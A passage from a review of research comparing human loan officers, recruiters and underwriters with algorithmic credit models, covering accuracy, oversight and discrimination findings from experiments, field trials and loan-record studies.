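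*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) tests the use of credit scores more directly. It recruited 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years in the field. After ten practice cases, each specialist approved or refused 50 real applications to Home Credit, an international lender. They saw the size of the loan, the regular payment, three credit scores, and the applicant's age, income and time in the current job. They earned 10 cents each time they approved someone who had repaid on time or refused someone who had not.

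A model trained on Home Credit's records estimated each applicant's chance of repaying. Every specialist reviewed five sets of ten applications in random order. In one set they had no help, in another they saw the model's exact percentage, and in the other three they saw only whether the percentage was above a threshold.

| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
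| Nothing | 68% |
| The exact percentage | 70% |
| Whether it was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether it was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether it was above 70 | 67% |

The model alone would have been right 82 per cent of the time, and a specialist who approved every applicant would have been right 66 per cent of the time. Specialists did not do significantly better with the exact percentage than with no help. They did best when they had less information, provided the threshold was 50.

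Dreyfuss and Hoong attribute this to the weight specialists gave their own impressions. Suppose the model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 55 per cent, and a specialist reading the file thinks it is 40. A specialist who sees the 55 may average the two figures, get 47.5 and refuse the loan. One who knows only that the model's figure is above 50 might guess about 75, since it could be anything up to 100. Averaging that with 40 gives 57.5, so the specialist approves the loan. Approval is the better choice here because the model had all the facts the specialist had, so the specialist's doubts added nothing to its estimate.

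The threshold of 50 suited this experiment because both kinds of mistake cost the same. A default costs the car buyer's bank far more than a repaid loan earns, so its cut-off is a 10 per cent chance of default. By the same reasoning, it should tell its underwriters whether the chance of repayment is above 90 per cent. A bank that divides its scores into red and green at a convenient round number may gain nothing, as happened with the thresholds of 30 and 70.

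Even the best format left the specialists eight points behind the model. Dreyfuss and Hoong keep a person in the process because law and liability often require one, and they offer no evidence that the person makes decisions more accurate. They could not have found much, because they chose a setting in which people had no information of their own. They argue that such settings are becoming more common as models take in more data. But the car buyer's underwriter knows about the buyer's illness, which the model can't take into account as long as the application form has no place for it.

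### Recruiters with better and worse machines

The override calculations in the previous section assumed that a reviewer stays equally alert as the machine improves. Dell'Acqua tested this assumption in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* with 181 freelance recruiters, who each judged 44 applicants for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua knew which applicants deserved an interview. The recruiters received their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

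Some recruiters had no machine, while the others had one that was right about 75 per cent, 85 per cent or over 99 per cent of the time and knew how accurate it was. All the recruiters judged four applicants unaided and eight more for practice, with feedback after each, before judging the 32 that counted.

| Machine's accuracy alone | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No machine | 72% |
| 75% | 75% |
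| 85% | 74% |
| Over 99% | 85% |

Recruiters without a machine spent about 20 seconds on each applicant. Those with the 75 per cent machine spent about ten seconds longer, but those with the 85 per cent machine spent no more time than those without one. Dell'Acqua concludes that people can become less careful and follow a machine when it is good, so a firm may get better joint decisions with a worse machine.

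The evidence for that conclusion is thinner than the title suggests. The one-point difference in accuracy between the two imperfect machines could easily be due to chance. The gap approached statistical significance only on a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence. The evidence is clearer that the weaker machine made people work harder, but a good machine did not make them work noticeably less than they would have alone.

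Sleepiness also cannot explain why recruiters with the 85 per cent machine were right only 74 per cent of the time, because a recruiter who accepted every recommendation would have been right 85 per cent of the time. These recruiters departed from the advice in about a quarter of cases, and were wrong to do so more often than they were right. Recruiters with the nearly perfect machine still made mistakes in 15 per cent of cases, almost all by overruling it. Experienced recruiters did worse with this machine than inexperienced ones. So a firm that must have a recruiter decide might consider Dell'Acqua's advice, but a firm free to choose would have done better to let the 85 per cent machine decide alone.

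### Whether reviewers stop a machine from discriminating

Most people who want a human in the loop care more about unfair treatment than about a few points of accuracy. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a machine that discriminated.

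The researchers first needed applicants whose behaviour they could observe. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany did two tasks. In one, they added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. In the other, they received a loan of 100 tokens, worth €4.30, which grew to 300 in a project, and they chose how much, if any, to repay the lender.

The researchers then trained random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, to predict who would come in the top 30 per cent. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score from a questionnaire about motivation and self-confidence. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly. Leaving out gender and nationality lowered accuracy in the lending task from 92 to 85 per cent. Both figures may be too high,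 because the researchers did not hold back a separate group of applicants for a final test.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals, half from banking and half from human resources, acted as decision-makers. They stated which characteristics they preferred in an applicant, then made 12 choices, each between two applicants. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. Those with an AI saw its grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The researchers told users of the generic version that it considered gender and nationality, and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

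Bankers earned whatever one of their chosen applicants had paid back, on average €4.40. Personnel professionals were paid for each addition that one of their chosen applicants had done correctly. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. They followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Without AI, they had favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the advantage for women but did not reduce the bias towards Germans. The generic AI shifted choices against women and Italians, leaving women at a disadvantage.

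German and Italian professionals tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Professionals who said they preferred a certain kind of applicant also chose more of that kind, and this link was equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, the rejection of good advice, rather than automation bias, its uncritical acceptance. They write that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences and followed the generic AI more when it agreed with them. Their measurements fit a simpler account better. Everyone seems to have given the advice a little weight, whatever its source, and added it to their existing preferences. If people had used the advice selectively, their preferences should have counted for more in some groups than in others. A lender would want an ethical reviewer to find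 the discriminatory part of the advice and discard it, and on either account these people did not.

The experiment can be criticised for paying people for repayment and additions but never for fairness, though a loan officer's employer often does the same. Greed is also a poor explanation for the choices of people who so often passed up profitable advice. A stronger objection is that the researchers treat any preference between men and women as discrimination, whereas some professionals may have favoured women deliberately, to make up for disadvantages elsewhere. If so, they were acting on a moral view, and the fair AI weakened its effect.

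Thirteen of the professionals later volunteered for interviews and group discussions. They distinguished their own biases from those of their employers and of society. Even so, they saw themselves as representing their employers and showed no willingness to challenge company guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They would let a machine analyse data, were less happy for it to guide decisions, and trusted it least with soft information. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override it, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

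Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common such attitudes are. Still, people seldom try to look good by admitting that they set aside their sense of fairness, so the admission deserves some weight. It means an employee may believe that a decision is unfair and make it anyway. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Centre's own account of the work, recommends moving from reliance on individual reviewers to a wider system with training, clear guidelines and continuous monitoring. If employees defer to company guidelines, a lender that wants fair decisions has good reason to write fairness into those guidelines.

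### Bias in the use of impartial advice

Earlier experiments suggested that a machine's advice can change more than a person's estimate of risk. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited members of the public through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. According to the abstract of *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a NeurIPS talk about their experiments on lending and pretrial release, participants who saw risk assessments showed more bias and became more averse to risk.

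The aversion to risk matters ethically because it can make lending stricter without anyone at the bank deciding that defaults matter more. If seeing "12 per cent" makes an underwriter fear default more, the underwriter in effect starts refusing applicants at a lower level of risk. These participants were not loan professionals, who may be more used to such figures.

Jung (2025), in *Generous to Men or Harsh to Women?*, worked with 720 loan officers from 29 microfinance lenders in Egypt. They judged past small-business loans, 60 per cent of which had been repaid, and earned or lost money depending on how each loan had turned out. Jung showed some officers a man's name and others a woman's on otherwise identical applications.

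In the first round, no officer had a machine's advice. Officers in the comparison group approved 75.2 per cent of applications with a man's name and 70.8 per cent of those with a woman's. The gap was 9.6 points among loans that later defaulted and not significant among loans that were repaid. Jung therefore describes the bias more as generosity towards men than as harshness towards women. It cost the lender money and may not have helped the men who defaulted.

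Male and female officers were about equally biased. Telling some officers beforehand how they had scored on a test of unconscious associations between men and careers did not significantly reduce the gap. Doubling the rewards and penalties closed it, because officers became more accurate about the men. Overall, the comparison group judged only 56 per cent of loans correctly, less than if they had approved every one.

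In the second round, some officers received advice from a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Jung fixed its recommendations in advance, so that they were right 80 per cent of the time and did not depend on the applicant's name. GPT-4o supplied only the reasons and the answers to questions. Its own predictions for these loans were right 48 per cent of the time. Officers who could read the advice but not reply judged 64 per cent of loans correctly, and those who could also ask questions judged 62 per cent correctly. Both groups did better than officers without advice but much worse than the advice itself.

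In every batch of ten loans, the chatbot wrongly recommended approving two that had defaulted. Officers who could only read the advice accepted these mistakes about equally for men and women. Among officers who could ask questions, the gap in favour of men was 11.3 points wider. They questioned the chatbot more often, and disagreed with it more strongly, when the bad loan had a woman's name. There was no such difference when the recommendations were correct.

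The officers' scrutiny was uneven between men and women, although we would hope that a careful reviewer asks questions. A lender that tested only the chatbot's recommendations would have found nothing wrong. To detect the problem, it would have had to compare the officers' questions and final decisions for men and women.

### Stakes, conversations and time

None of these professionals was deciding whether a real customer got a loan. In the European experiment the chosen applicants received a few euros, and in the American and Egyptian ones the loans had ended long before. Low stakes could make people judge worse than they would at work. Jung's officers lost their bias when their pay depended more on the result, and someone who can picture the car buyer losing her job might read her file more carefully than someone earning 10 cents. But real stakes also bring pressures that these tasks lack,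 because an employer sees a loan officer's bad approvals and hardly ever sees the mistaken refusals.

The tasks also remove much of what an underwriter could add, because participants could not telephone an applicant, ask for a document or hear why a payment was late. Some of the European professionals questioned the choice of characteristics they had to judge by. These experiments therefore test fairly well how people combine a machine's estimate with a file they can both read, but they give little idea of how often a conversation reveals a fact that justifies overriding the estimate. A lender had already approved all the loans in the American and Egyptian experiments, so the experiments left out refused applicants whom a more generous underwriter might have accepted.

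An experiment of about an hour is too short to show how a reviewer's attention changes over months, but Dell'Acqua's figures hint that it may decline. In the first half of the scored applications, recruiters with the 75 per cent machine spent about 12 seconds longer on each than recruiters without a machine. In the second half, they spent about eight seconds longer.

Most importantly for the claim that people should make the ethical judgements, the researchers scored decisions by repayment, sums or mathematical ability. An underwriter who approved the car buyer because nobody should suffer twice for an illness would have lost 10 cents if she defaulted, however good the reason. Like the audits of language models, the experiments can show whether a surname or a nationality is ignored. But no applicant in them had a claim to mercy, so they don't show how well people recognise one.

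## Randomised trials inside working lenders

In a trial inside a working lender, employees make real lending decisions under their usual pay and targets, and can use what they know about a customer. A lender that automates its decisions may also have safer customers or better managers than one that relies on underwriters, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of automation. If one lender instead assigns each application at random to a machine or an underwriter, the two sets of applications will be alike on average, and any later difference in results comes from how the lender decided them. The borrowers in the two groups may still differ, because the machine and the underwriters may approve different applicants.

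### Suppliers who could adjust a credit line

*Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) studied 428 suppliers that lend to business customers by letting them pay for goods after delivery. The suppliers bought credit scores from Credit2B, whose model estimated whether each customer would pay on time and recommended a credit line, the most that the customer should owe.

At the end of November 2018, Credit2B gave a randomly chosen half of the lenders a slider that started at the recommended credit line. They could move it up or down "to incorporate your expertise and private information". The other lenders saw only the recommendation. None of the lenders knew they were in an experiment.

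Lenders without a slider could also depart from the model's recommendation. Before the trial, the amount lent typically differed from the recommendation by about half, and some lenders could depart from it with a senior manager's approval. The slider made departures easier because it changed the credit report that most lenders needed to approve a loan. Among lenders who had the slider, the gap between loan and recommendation widened by about 18 percentage points more than in the comparison group. The trial therefore compares more human discretion with less, and does not show how the model would have done alone.

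Lenders with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer but larger increases, and moved credit towards customers with lower scores. Even so, late payments fell by 13 per cent more than in the comparison group. Customers' scores from Experian, a separate credit bureau, rose by two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

The gains were concentrated among privately owned firms with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Extra discretion made no clear difference for listed companies or for private firms that used social media. Costello and colleagues infer that models now have enough data on firms with a public presence, and that people help when there is little public information. Notes in Credit2B's files show the kind of thing suppliers know about such firms. One customer had promised, "Rest assured, we will eventually pay you guys", because the supplier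 had offered it 45 days to pay from the start.

When many suppliers competed for the same customers, discretion made payment worse. Yet total orders rose by 68 per cent more for lenders with the slider. A supplier may accept some late payments to win business, whereas Credit2B had trained its model only to predict late payment. Whether people did badly with these customers therefore depends on whether one counts payment or orders. However, the order figures cover each lender's whole business, so we can't tell from them whether the late payers placed the extra orders.

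The trial has several weaknesses. The researchers followed payments for only two months and had to infer slider use from the amounts lent. They chose the subgroups without registering a plan in advance. An automated search later picked out much the same kinds of customer, but it looked for the largest changes in credit lines, not for changes that had helped. Costello also served on Credit2B's advisory board.

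### Car loans from a machine or an underwriter

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a trial in which a machine replaced the underwriter altogether. A large American lender buys car loans from dealers, mostly loans to people with poor credit records. The dealer sends a buyer's application to several lenders, and those that want the loan bid for it. From 2013, this lender randomly assigned each application to an underwriter or a machine. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans, according to a 2021 presentation by Jansen and colleagues.

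The machine used a fairly simple equation to estimate the risk of default from facts such as income and credit score. Underwriters used the lender's guidelines to sort applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

The machine's loans were 10.2 per cent more profitable than the underwriters'. Profit averaged 26.4 per cent of the money invested on the underwriters' loans and 2.7 percentage points more on the machine's. The machine's loans carried interest rates 0.44 points higher, yet their default rate was 1.6 points lower, a relative difference of 6.8 per cent. Some of the loans were still running, so their profit is partly an estimate. Among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, the profit gap was similar, at 2.5 points.

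The underwriters did worst against the machine on difficult cases, although people often defend underwriters as better at these. The machine's lead was largest, at 5.3 points, for borrowers with low credit scores and heavy debts. The researchers also measured how hard each loan's outcome was to predict, and the underwriters fell further behind as prediction became harder. According to *Rise of the Machines*, people and machine performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans. But in the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, the machine is ahead in all nine combinations of credit score and debt, by at least 1.8 points.

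These results could reflect the underwriters' poor judgement or poor incentives in how the lender paid them. Indarte (2021), in a discussion also titled *Rise of the Machines*, notes that they earned an average of about $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. The per-contract pay gave underwriters a reason to offer low interest rates, since a lower rate makes a bid more likely to win.

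The effect of pay is clearest at one of the lender's limits. If a high-risk borrower wanted to borrow more than 125 per cent of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. The underwriters' loans clustered just below 125 per cent, where borrowers were unusually risky. For these loans, the machine's lead in profit grew to 7.5 points, and its default rate after three years was 8 points lower. Indarte suggests that complicated loans may also be easier to manipulate, so the underwriters' poor results on them could reflect incentives more than ability. Either way, a lender that let these underwriters make exceptions for hardship would be giving discretion to people with a financial reason to misuse it.

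The lender's profit rose, but it is unclear whether borrowers benefited. After allowing for recorded differences between borrowers, cars and loans, the machine's interest rates were 0.29 percentage points higher and its default rate was 2.1 percentage points lower. On an $18,000 loan over six years at 19 per cent, the extra interest is about $3 a month, or a little over $200 over the full term. If 100 borrowers pay this and the machine's decisions prevent two of them from defaulting, the group gains only if avoiding a default is worth more than roughly $10,000 to each of the two. This calculation favours the machine, because some of the fall in defaults may come from people it turned away who then defaulted on a loan from another lender.

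Neither the machine's lead in profit nor its share of the loans varied clearly with the share of black, Asian or Hispanic workers in the dealer's area. But the researchers had no data on refused applicants, so they could not test whether people or the machine refused anyone unfairly. Indarte points out that this gap also makes it harder to check that the lender assigned applications at random.

### Microloan evaluators who could overrule the algorithm

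*The Power of Disagreement*, by Hongchang Wang, Yingjie Zhang and Tian Lu, tests something the car lender never tried, which is combining human judgement with an algorithm's. Loan evaluators judged each application alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about applicants, and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons. The final decisions were better than both the evaluators' unaided decisions and the algorithm's. The average laboratory experiment has not found such an improvement.

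Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the gains came from a small number of well-chosen overrides. Frequent disagreement made decisions worse. Evaluators were best at choosing what to override when the algorithm's displayed reasons did not seem to fit its recommendation, as would happen if it recommended refusing the car buyer but listed her steady job and moderate debts as its main reasons. Seeing the reasons made evaluators' disagreements more accurate but not much more frequent. Wrongful refusals fell without a significant rise in approvals of people who later defaulted.

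In this trial, differences in how evaluators and the algorithm decided led to more disagreement but not to better decisions. This weakens the argument, sometimes made, that a human reviewer is valuable simply because people and machines think differently. According to Lu's research page, *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons increased the benefit of working together when they had plenty of information and reduced it when they had little. Evaluators probably need other facts to check a reason against.

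Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a companion trial at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators saw either 12 facts about an applicant, such as income and payment history, or about 70. The longer list included alcohol and tobacco purchases, phone use, spending on online games, and how often the applicant visited malls or hospitals. *Better together* (2025), an article from the W. P. Carey School of Business at Lu's university, gives these default rates.

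| Who decided | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | almost 12.8% |
| People with about 70 facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone with about 70 facts | 5.2% |
| People with about 70 facts and the AI's explained recommendation | 3.1% |

People improved on the machine's decisions only when they had both the longer list and the explanations. Lu and Zhang report more accurate predictions as well as a lower default rate, so the lower rate is probably not due only to the lender refusing more people.

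The AI had also introduced a gender bias, because it relied heavily on gaming to judge creditworthiness and men are more likely than women to play games. Evaluators who had both the explanations and the longer list reconsidered the AI's recommendations, connected facts that it had overlooked, and narrowed the gap between men and women.

The evaluators in the trial appear to have recognised an unfair criterion and corrected for it, but they may instead have had a bias towards women that offset the machine's bias towards men. Lu and other colleagues found such a bias in a separate study of microloan decisions, described on Lu's research page. Human evaluators in that study favoured women, partly because of their preferences and partly because of their beliefs about risk. Removing either bias would have made lending both fairer and more profitable.

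Lu and Zhang suggest letting the machine decide borderline cases and giving people the irregular ones, in which the facts do not form a familiar pattern. Banks with a gray zone do nearly the opposite, so an underwriter would review the car buyer's application. Under Lu and Zhang's division, the machine might decide it, unless her two missed payments looked odd beside an otherwise steady record.

### What people knew that the machine did not

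Extra knowledge did not reliably make people better than the machine. Suppliers deal with the same customers month after month, and they did better when they could use what they had learned about firms with little public presence. An early draft of *Human vs. Machine* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) says that dealers also occasionally told the car lender's underwriters things that helped a buyer get credit. But the dealer wanted to sell a car and the underwriter wanted a commission, so neither had much reason to bring up bad news.

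The microloan evaluators had no private source of information, but they improved on the algorithm because they understood what the facts meant. For instance, they understood that someone who never plays online games may still be careful with money. A better model might learn this too, so the advantage may not last. A supplier's advantage from what it has heard from a customer is more likely to last, because no model can use that information until somebody records it. Consistent with this, *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) finds from loan records that officers add more to small-business lending when they collect and use more soft information.

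Soft information can also become less useful. In another trial on Lu's research page, 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications, and the researchers varied how many applicants had used a language model to help write them. When 15 to 30 per cent had done so, evaluators approved more of the qualified applicants and defaults did not change. At 60 to 75 per cent, the applications became too alike for evaluators to tell good borrowers from bad. Evaluators then made less effort and refused more of the qualified applicants, without approving fewer who would default. A letter from the car buyer explaining her illness may count for little once every applicant can send an equally persuasive one.

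### Profit, repayment and fair treatment

The fall in wrongful refusals is the closest of these results to an ethical improvement, because it helped people who deserved loans without a significant rise in bad ones, but it does not show which groups benefited. A lower default rate is usually good for borrowers as well as lenders, provided the lender has not achieved it by turning away people who would have repaid. Profit is a worse guide because a lender can raise it by charging more. Most of these trials are designed from the lender's point of view, but *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a savings-bank trial of investment advice, tests whether human involvement benefits customers.

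Lu and other colleagues have also tried to make reviewers more considerate. In one microlending trial, they prompted evaluators to consider the applicant's circumstances from the applicant's perspective. The evaluators deliberated more carefully and decided more accurately. In another, the researchers told evaluators that they, not the AI, had primary authority. These evaluators felt more responsible and examined the information more closely, and their decisions were no less effective. The results are encouraging for anyone who fears that empathy makes lending careless, but they concern whether the decisions were accurate, not whether they were just.

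Chan (2026) tested a moral choice more directly in *Preference for Explainable AI*. Participants acted as loan officers and decided on real $10,000 loans from a private American lender, using an AI's predictions of default. When an explanation revealed that the AI penalised non-white or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its recommendation, although following it would have maximised profit. Such explanations may work better than general warnings about what an AI might do. The professionals in the European Commission's experiment received a general warning but still followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one.

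When their bonuses depended on repayment, Chan's participants asked for the AI's predictions but avoided its explanations. They avoided the explanations less when Chan presented them as purely financial or hid the borrowers' demographic details, so they were probably not just avoiding the effort of reading. A lender that ties underwriters' bonuses to repayment may therefore discourage them from looking for the discrimination it expects them to catch.

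## What loan records show about human and automated decisions

Few lenders run randomised trials, but every lender keeps records of its past loans. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, and the decisions had real consequences for applicants. However, the records cannot show whether refused applicants would have repaid.

Loan records don't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, which makes it hard to compare people with machines. Suppose an underwriter approved 80 of 100 applicants, and a researcher's model would have approved 65 of those 80 and 15 of the 20 the underwriter refused. The researcher can count how many of the 65 repaid but has no results for the 15. Assuming that the 15 would have repaid as often as approved applicants with similar files could overestimate how well the model performs, because the underwriter may have refused them for something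 outside the file, such as an evasive answer on the telephone.

### The outcome test

Discrimination is hard to detect for the same reason. If a lender refuses more immigrants than natives, it may be prejudiced, or the immigrants may be riskier in ways that researchers can't see. The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at how the loans turn out instead. A lender that holds immigrants to a higher standard will approve only the better prospects, so immigrants who narrowly get a loan will be more profitable than natives who narrowly get one. In this outcome test, higher profits on loans to a group suggest that the lender was too hard on it, and lower profits suggest that the lender favoured it.

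Becker's reasoning applies to borderline borrowers, but averages are the easiest thing to calculate from loan records. Suppose a bank refuses everyone whose default probability is above 10 per cent. Among approved borrowers in group A, half have a risk of 2 per cent and half a risk of 8 per cent, so 5 per cent default. In group B, a tenth have a risk of 2 per cent and the rest a risk of 8 per cent, so 7.4 per cent default. Anyone comparing the averages would conclude that the bank had favoured group B, although it applied the same cut-off to everyone. Averages can also hide a real bias if the group held to the stricter standard has fewer very safe borrowers.

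Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, isolated the borderline cases at a British lender that made small, very expensive loans. Its branches assigned first-time applicants to loan examiners in rotation, so strict and lenient examiners saw similar people. If a strict examiner lends to 60 out of 100 similar applicants and a lenient one lends to 70, the extra ten are the borderline cases. The average profit on a borderline loan is the lenient examiner's total profit minus the strict examiner's, divided by ten. This can be calculated without guessing how the refused applicants would have behaved, but it assumes that a lenient examiner would approve anyone a strict one would.

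The records covered 45,507 applications and 254 examiners between 2012 and 2014.

| Borderline borrowers | Lender's average long-run profit |
|---|---|
| Native-born | £197 |
| Immigrants | £767 |
| Younger | £340 |
| Older | £688 |

By Becker's reasoning, the examiners were too hard on immigrants and older people but treated men and women about equally. A comparison of average profits would have put the gap between immigrants and natives at only £102 and wrongly suggested a bias against women.

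Dobbie and colleagues blame the examiners' pay more than prejudice. The lender made most of its money from customers who topped up their loans over the next year or two, but an examiner's bonus depended on how many loans they made and how many of those defaulted within the first few months. The lender would have struggled to base bonuses on long-run results, because 62 per cent of examiners left within six months. Immigrants and older people were more likely to default early than other applicants with the same long-run value to the lender, so an examiner who wanted a bonus had a reason to refuse them.

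Two further facts support this explanation. The lender sent foreign-born applicants to examiners of the same ethnic background, which makes hostility to foreigners less likely. Dobbie and colleagues also found no significant bias against any group when they repeated the outcome test using early default instead of long-run profit. This second result provides only limited support because the estimates were imprecise. The gap in early default between borderline immigrants and natives was 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of more than 20 percentage points.

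Dobbie and colleagues also estimated the results if a machine had made the decisions by predicting long-run profit. The lender would have earned about 61 per cent more per applicant on the borderline cases and 21 per cent more overall, and the bias would have disappeared. However, the examiners' choices closely resembled those of a rule designed to minimise early default, so a machine trained on early default would have turned away much the same immigrants. Much of the improvement came from targeting long-run profit instead of early default, which is a decision for managers.

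An outcome test based on profit can show that a lender passed up good business with a group, but not whether the group would have been better off with the loans. The average loan here was about £290 at 663 per cent annual interest, and about 45 per cent of borderline borrowers defaulted on their first loan. Immigrants were more profitable over the long run, and most long-run profit came from repeated borrowing at such rates. Ending the examiners' bias would have meant selling immigrants more of these loans.

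### Race in business loans and mortgages

Researchers can also avoid the problem of unseen risk by studying loans on which the lender can't lose money. In 2020 the American government set up the Paycheck Protection Program to help small businesses through the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and fixed their size at 2.5 times a firm's monthly payroll. Lenders received far more applications than they could process and had little guidance on whom to serve first. They had no reason to worry about default, so credit risk could not justify serving white owners ahead of black owners.

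In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) used business owners' names and locations to estimate their race for 4.2 million of these loans. Black-owned firms received 26.5 per cent of the loans made by fintech companies, the online lenders that had automated the most, and 3.3 per cent of those made by small banks. This difference could reflect where black owners applied, so Howell and colleagues also looked at 20 small and medium-sized banks that automated their processing while the programme was running. Before automating, these banks made 4.4 per cent of their loans to black-owned firms. Afterwards, that share rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not automate.

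Part of the increase came from causes other than prejudice. Automation makes small loans cheaper to process, which black-owned firms tended to need, and helps banks serve places where they have no branches. Comparing firms of similar size and location reduced the effect to 4.3 points, which was still nearly enough to double the banks' lending to black-owned firms. The effect was larger in areas with more racial hostility, which the researchers measured in several ways, including how often people there made racist Google searches. That pattern is difficult to explain without some human bias.

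Lendio, an online marketplace, passed about 280,000 applications to lenders more or less at random, and applicants had no say in where theirs went. Fintech lenders treated black-owned and other firms alike. Conventional lenders were 3.9 percentage points less likely to lend to black-owned firms than to other firms, and the gap was wider at small banks. Black-owned firms whose applications went to a conventional lender were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up with no loan from the programme at all.

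These results are evidence against leaving routine processing to people, but they provide little evidence about credit scores, because the software checked payrolls, tax documents and eligibility and didn't need to predict who would repay. One of the researchers also worked for Ocrolus, which processes financial documents for lenders.

Human bias appears to be much smaller in recent mortgage lending. In 2018 and 2019, American lenders refused about 18 per cent of black applicants, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Most lenders first get a recommendation from an automated system run by one of the government-backed mortgage institutions. The system is not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, but lenders can depart from its recommendation, possibly in a biased way. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) used confidential records to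 compare applicants with the same recommendation and similar credit scores, debts and deposits. Lenders refused black applicants 2 percentage points more often than comparable white applicants, and Hispanic and Asian applicants about 1 point more often. Munnell and colleagues made a similar comparison with data from the early 1990s and found a gap of about 8 points for black and Hispanic applicants.

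Bhutta and colleagues argue that even the remaining gap overstates discrimination:

1. The automated systems cannot use race.
2. Yet they recommended approval less often for minority applicants than for white applicants who looked equally risky in the researchers' data.
3. So the systems must have used relevant facts missing from that data, such as an applicant's savings.
4. Lenders with strict standards probably give such facts more weight. If the facts explain the remaining gap, it should be wider at strict lenders.
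5. It was wider there, and close to zero at the most lenient lenders.

Strict lenders might instead be more prejudiced, which would produce the same pattern. But their loans also performed better than expected from the recorded facts, which is consistent with the lenders responding to real risks.

Unlike Howell and colleagues, Bhutta and colleagues found no clear sign that the gap was smaller at fintech lenders or larger in areas with more racial hostility. The two findings are compatible, because employees had much more freedom in the pandemic programme, where they had to choose quickly among thousands of applicants with few rules. A mortgage underwriter starts from a race-blind recommendation and knows that the government collects data on refusals by race. If this explains the difference, the amount of discretion and scrutiny matters more than whether a person is involved. Bhutta and colleagues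 did find that lenders gave minority borrowers poorer service, which approval rates do not capture.

Estimates of discrimination also depend on which facts researchers hold constant. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) estimated gaps in refusals of 7 to 10 points, but Bhutta and colleagues point out that this estimate does not account for credit scores. Accounting for scores makes sense if the aim is to find out whether lenders treat people with the same record differently. But it leaves out any discrimination at school or work that lowered someone's score, and any errors in the credit reports. Better models may not close much of the larger gap estimated without scores. Bhutta and colleagues cite *Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022), which found that more sophisticated predictions of risk could reduce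 differences in refusals slightly.

### A model that misjudged women and black borrowers

Taking people out of the decision does not guarantee equal treatment. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 personal loans that a large American fintech platform made in 2019. No employee took part in approving or pricing the loans, and the model did not use race or gender. American lenders are generally not allowed to collect this information for loans other than mortgages, so the platform estimated it from names and addresses for the audit.

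Coots and colleagues used an outcome test based on price. A lender that sets each interest rate to match the borrower's risk should expect about the same return on every loan, so differences in average returns can reveal bias even when one group is riskier than another. Loans to black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent a year, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent. Loans to men returned 8.3 per cent and loans to women 9.1 per cent. Black borrowers and men had therefore paid too little for their risk, and women had paid too much.

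This lender aimed for higher returns from riskier borrowers rather than the same return on every loan, which makes the gaps harder to excuse. Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups and the lender had set higher targets for them, so their loans should have earned more than the others. Coots and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated what the returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, so differences in how well groups shopped around do not explain the gaps.

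They traced the gaps to the platform's model. The platform would not share its risk scores, so they built their own model from the same facts about borrowers. It underestimated how often black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would. The platform's model probably made the same errors, since black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers at the same interest rate, and women defaulted less often than men.

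Adding race and gender to the rebuilt model corrected its calibration errors for every group but hardly changed its overall accuracy. The chance of ranking a defaulter as riskier than someone who repaid rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. A lender that checked only overall accuracy would have missed the calibration errors.

The test covers only people who got loans, so a lender that refused minority applicants at random but charged the rest a fair price could still pass. It also covers only one lender, although Coots and colleagues cite other research in which credit scores underestimated risk for black borrowers and overestimated it for women.

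### Same file or same risk

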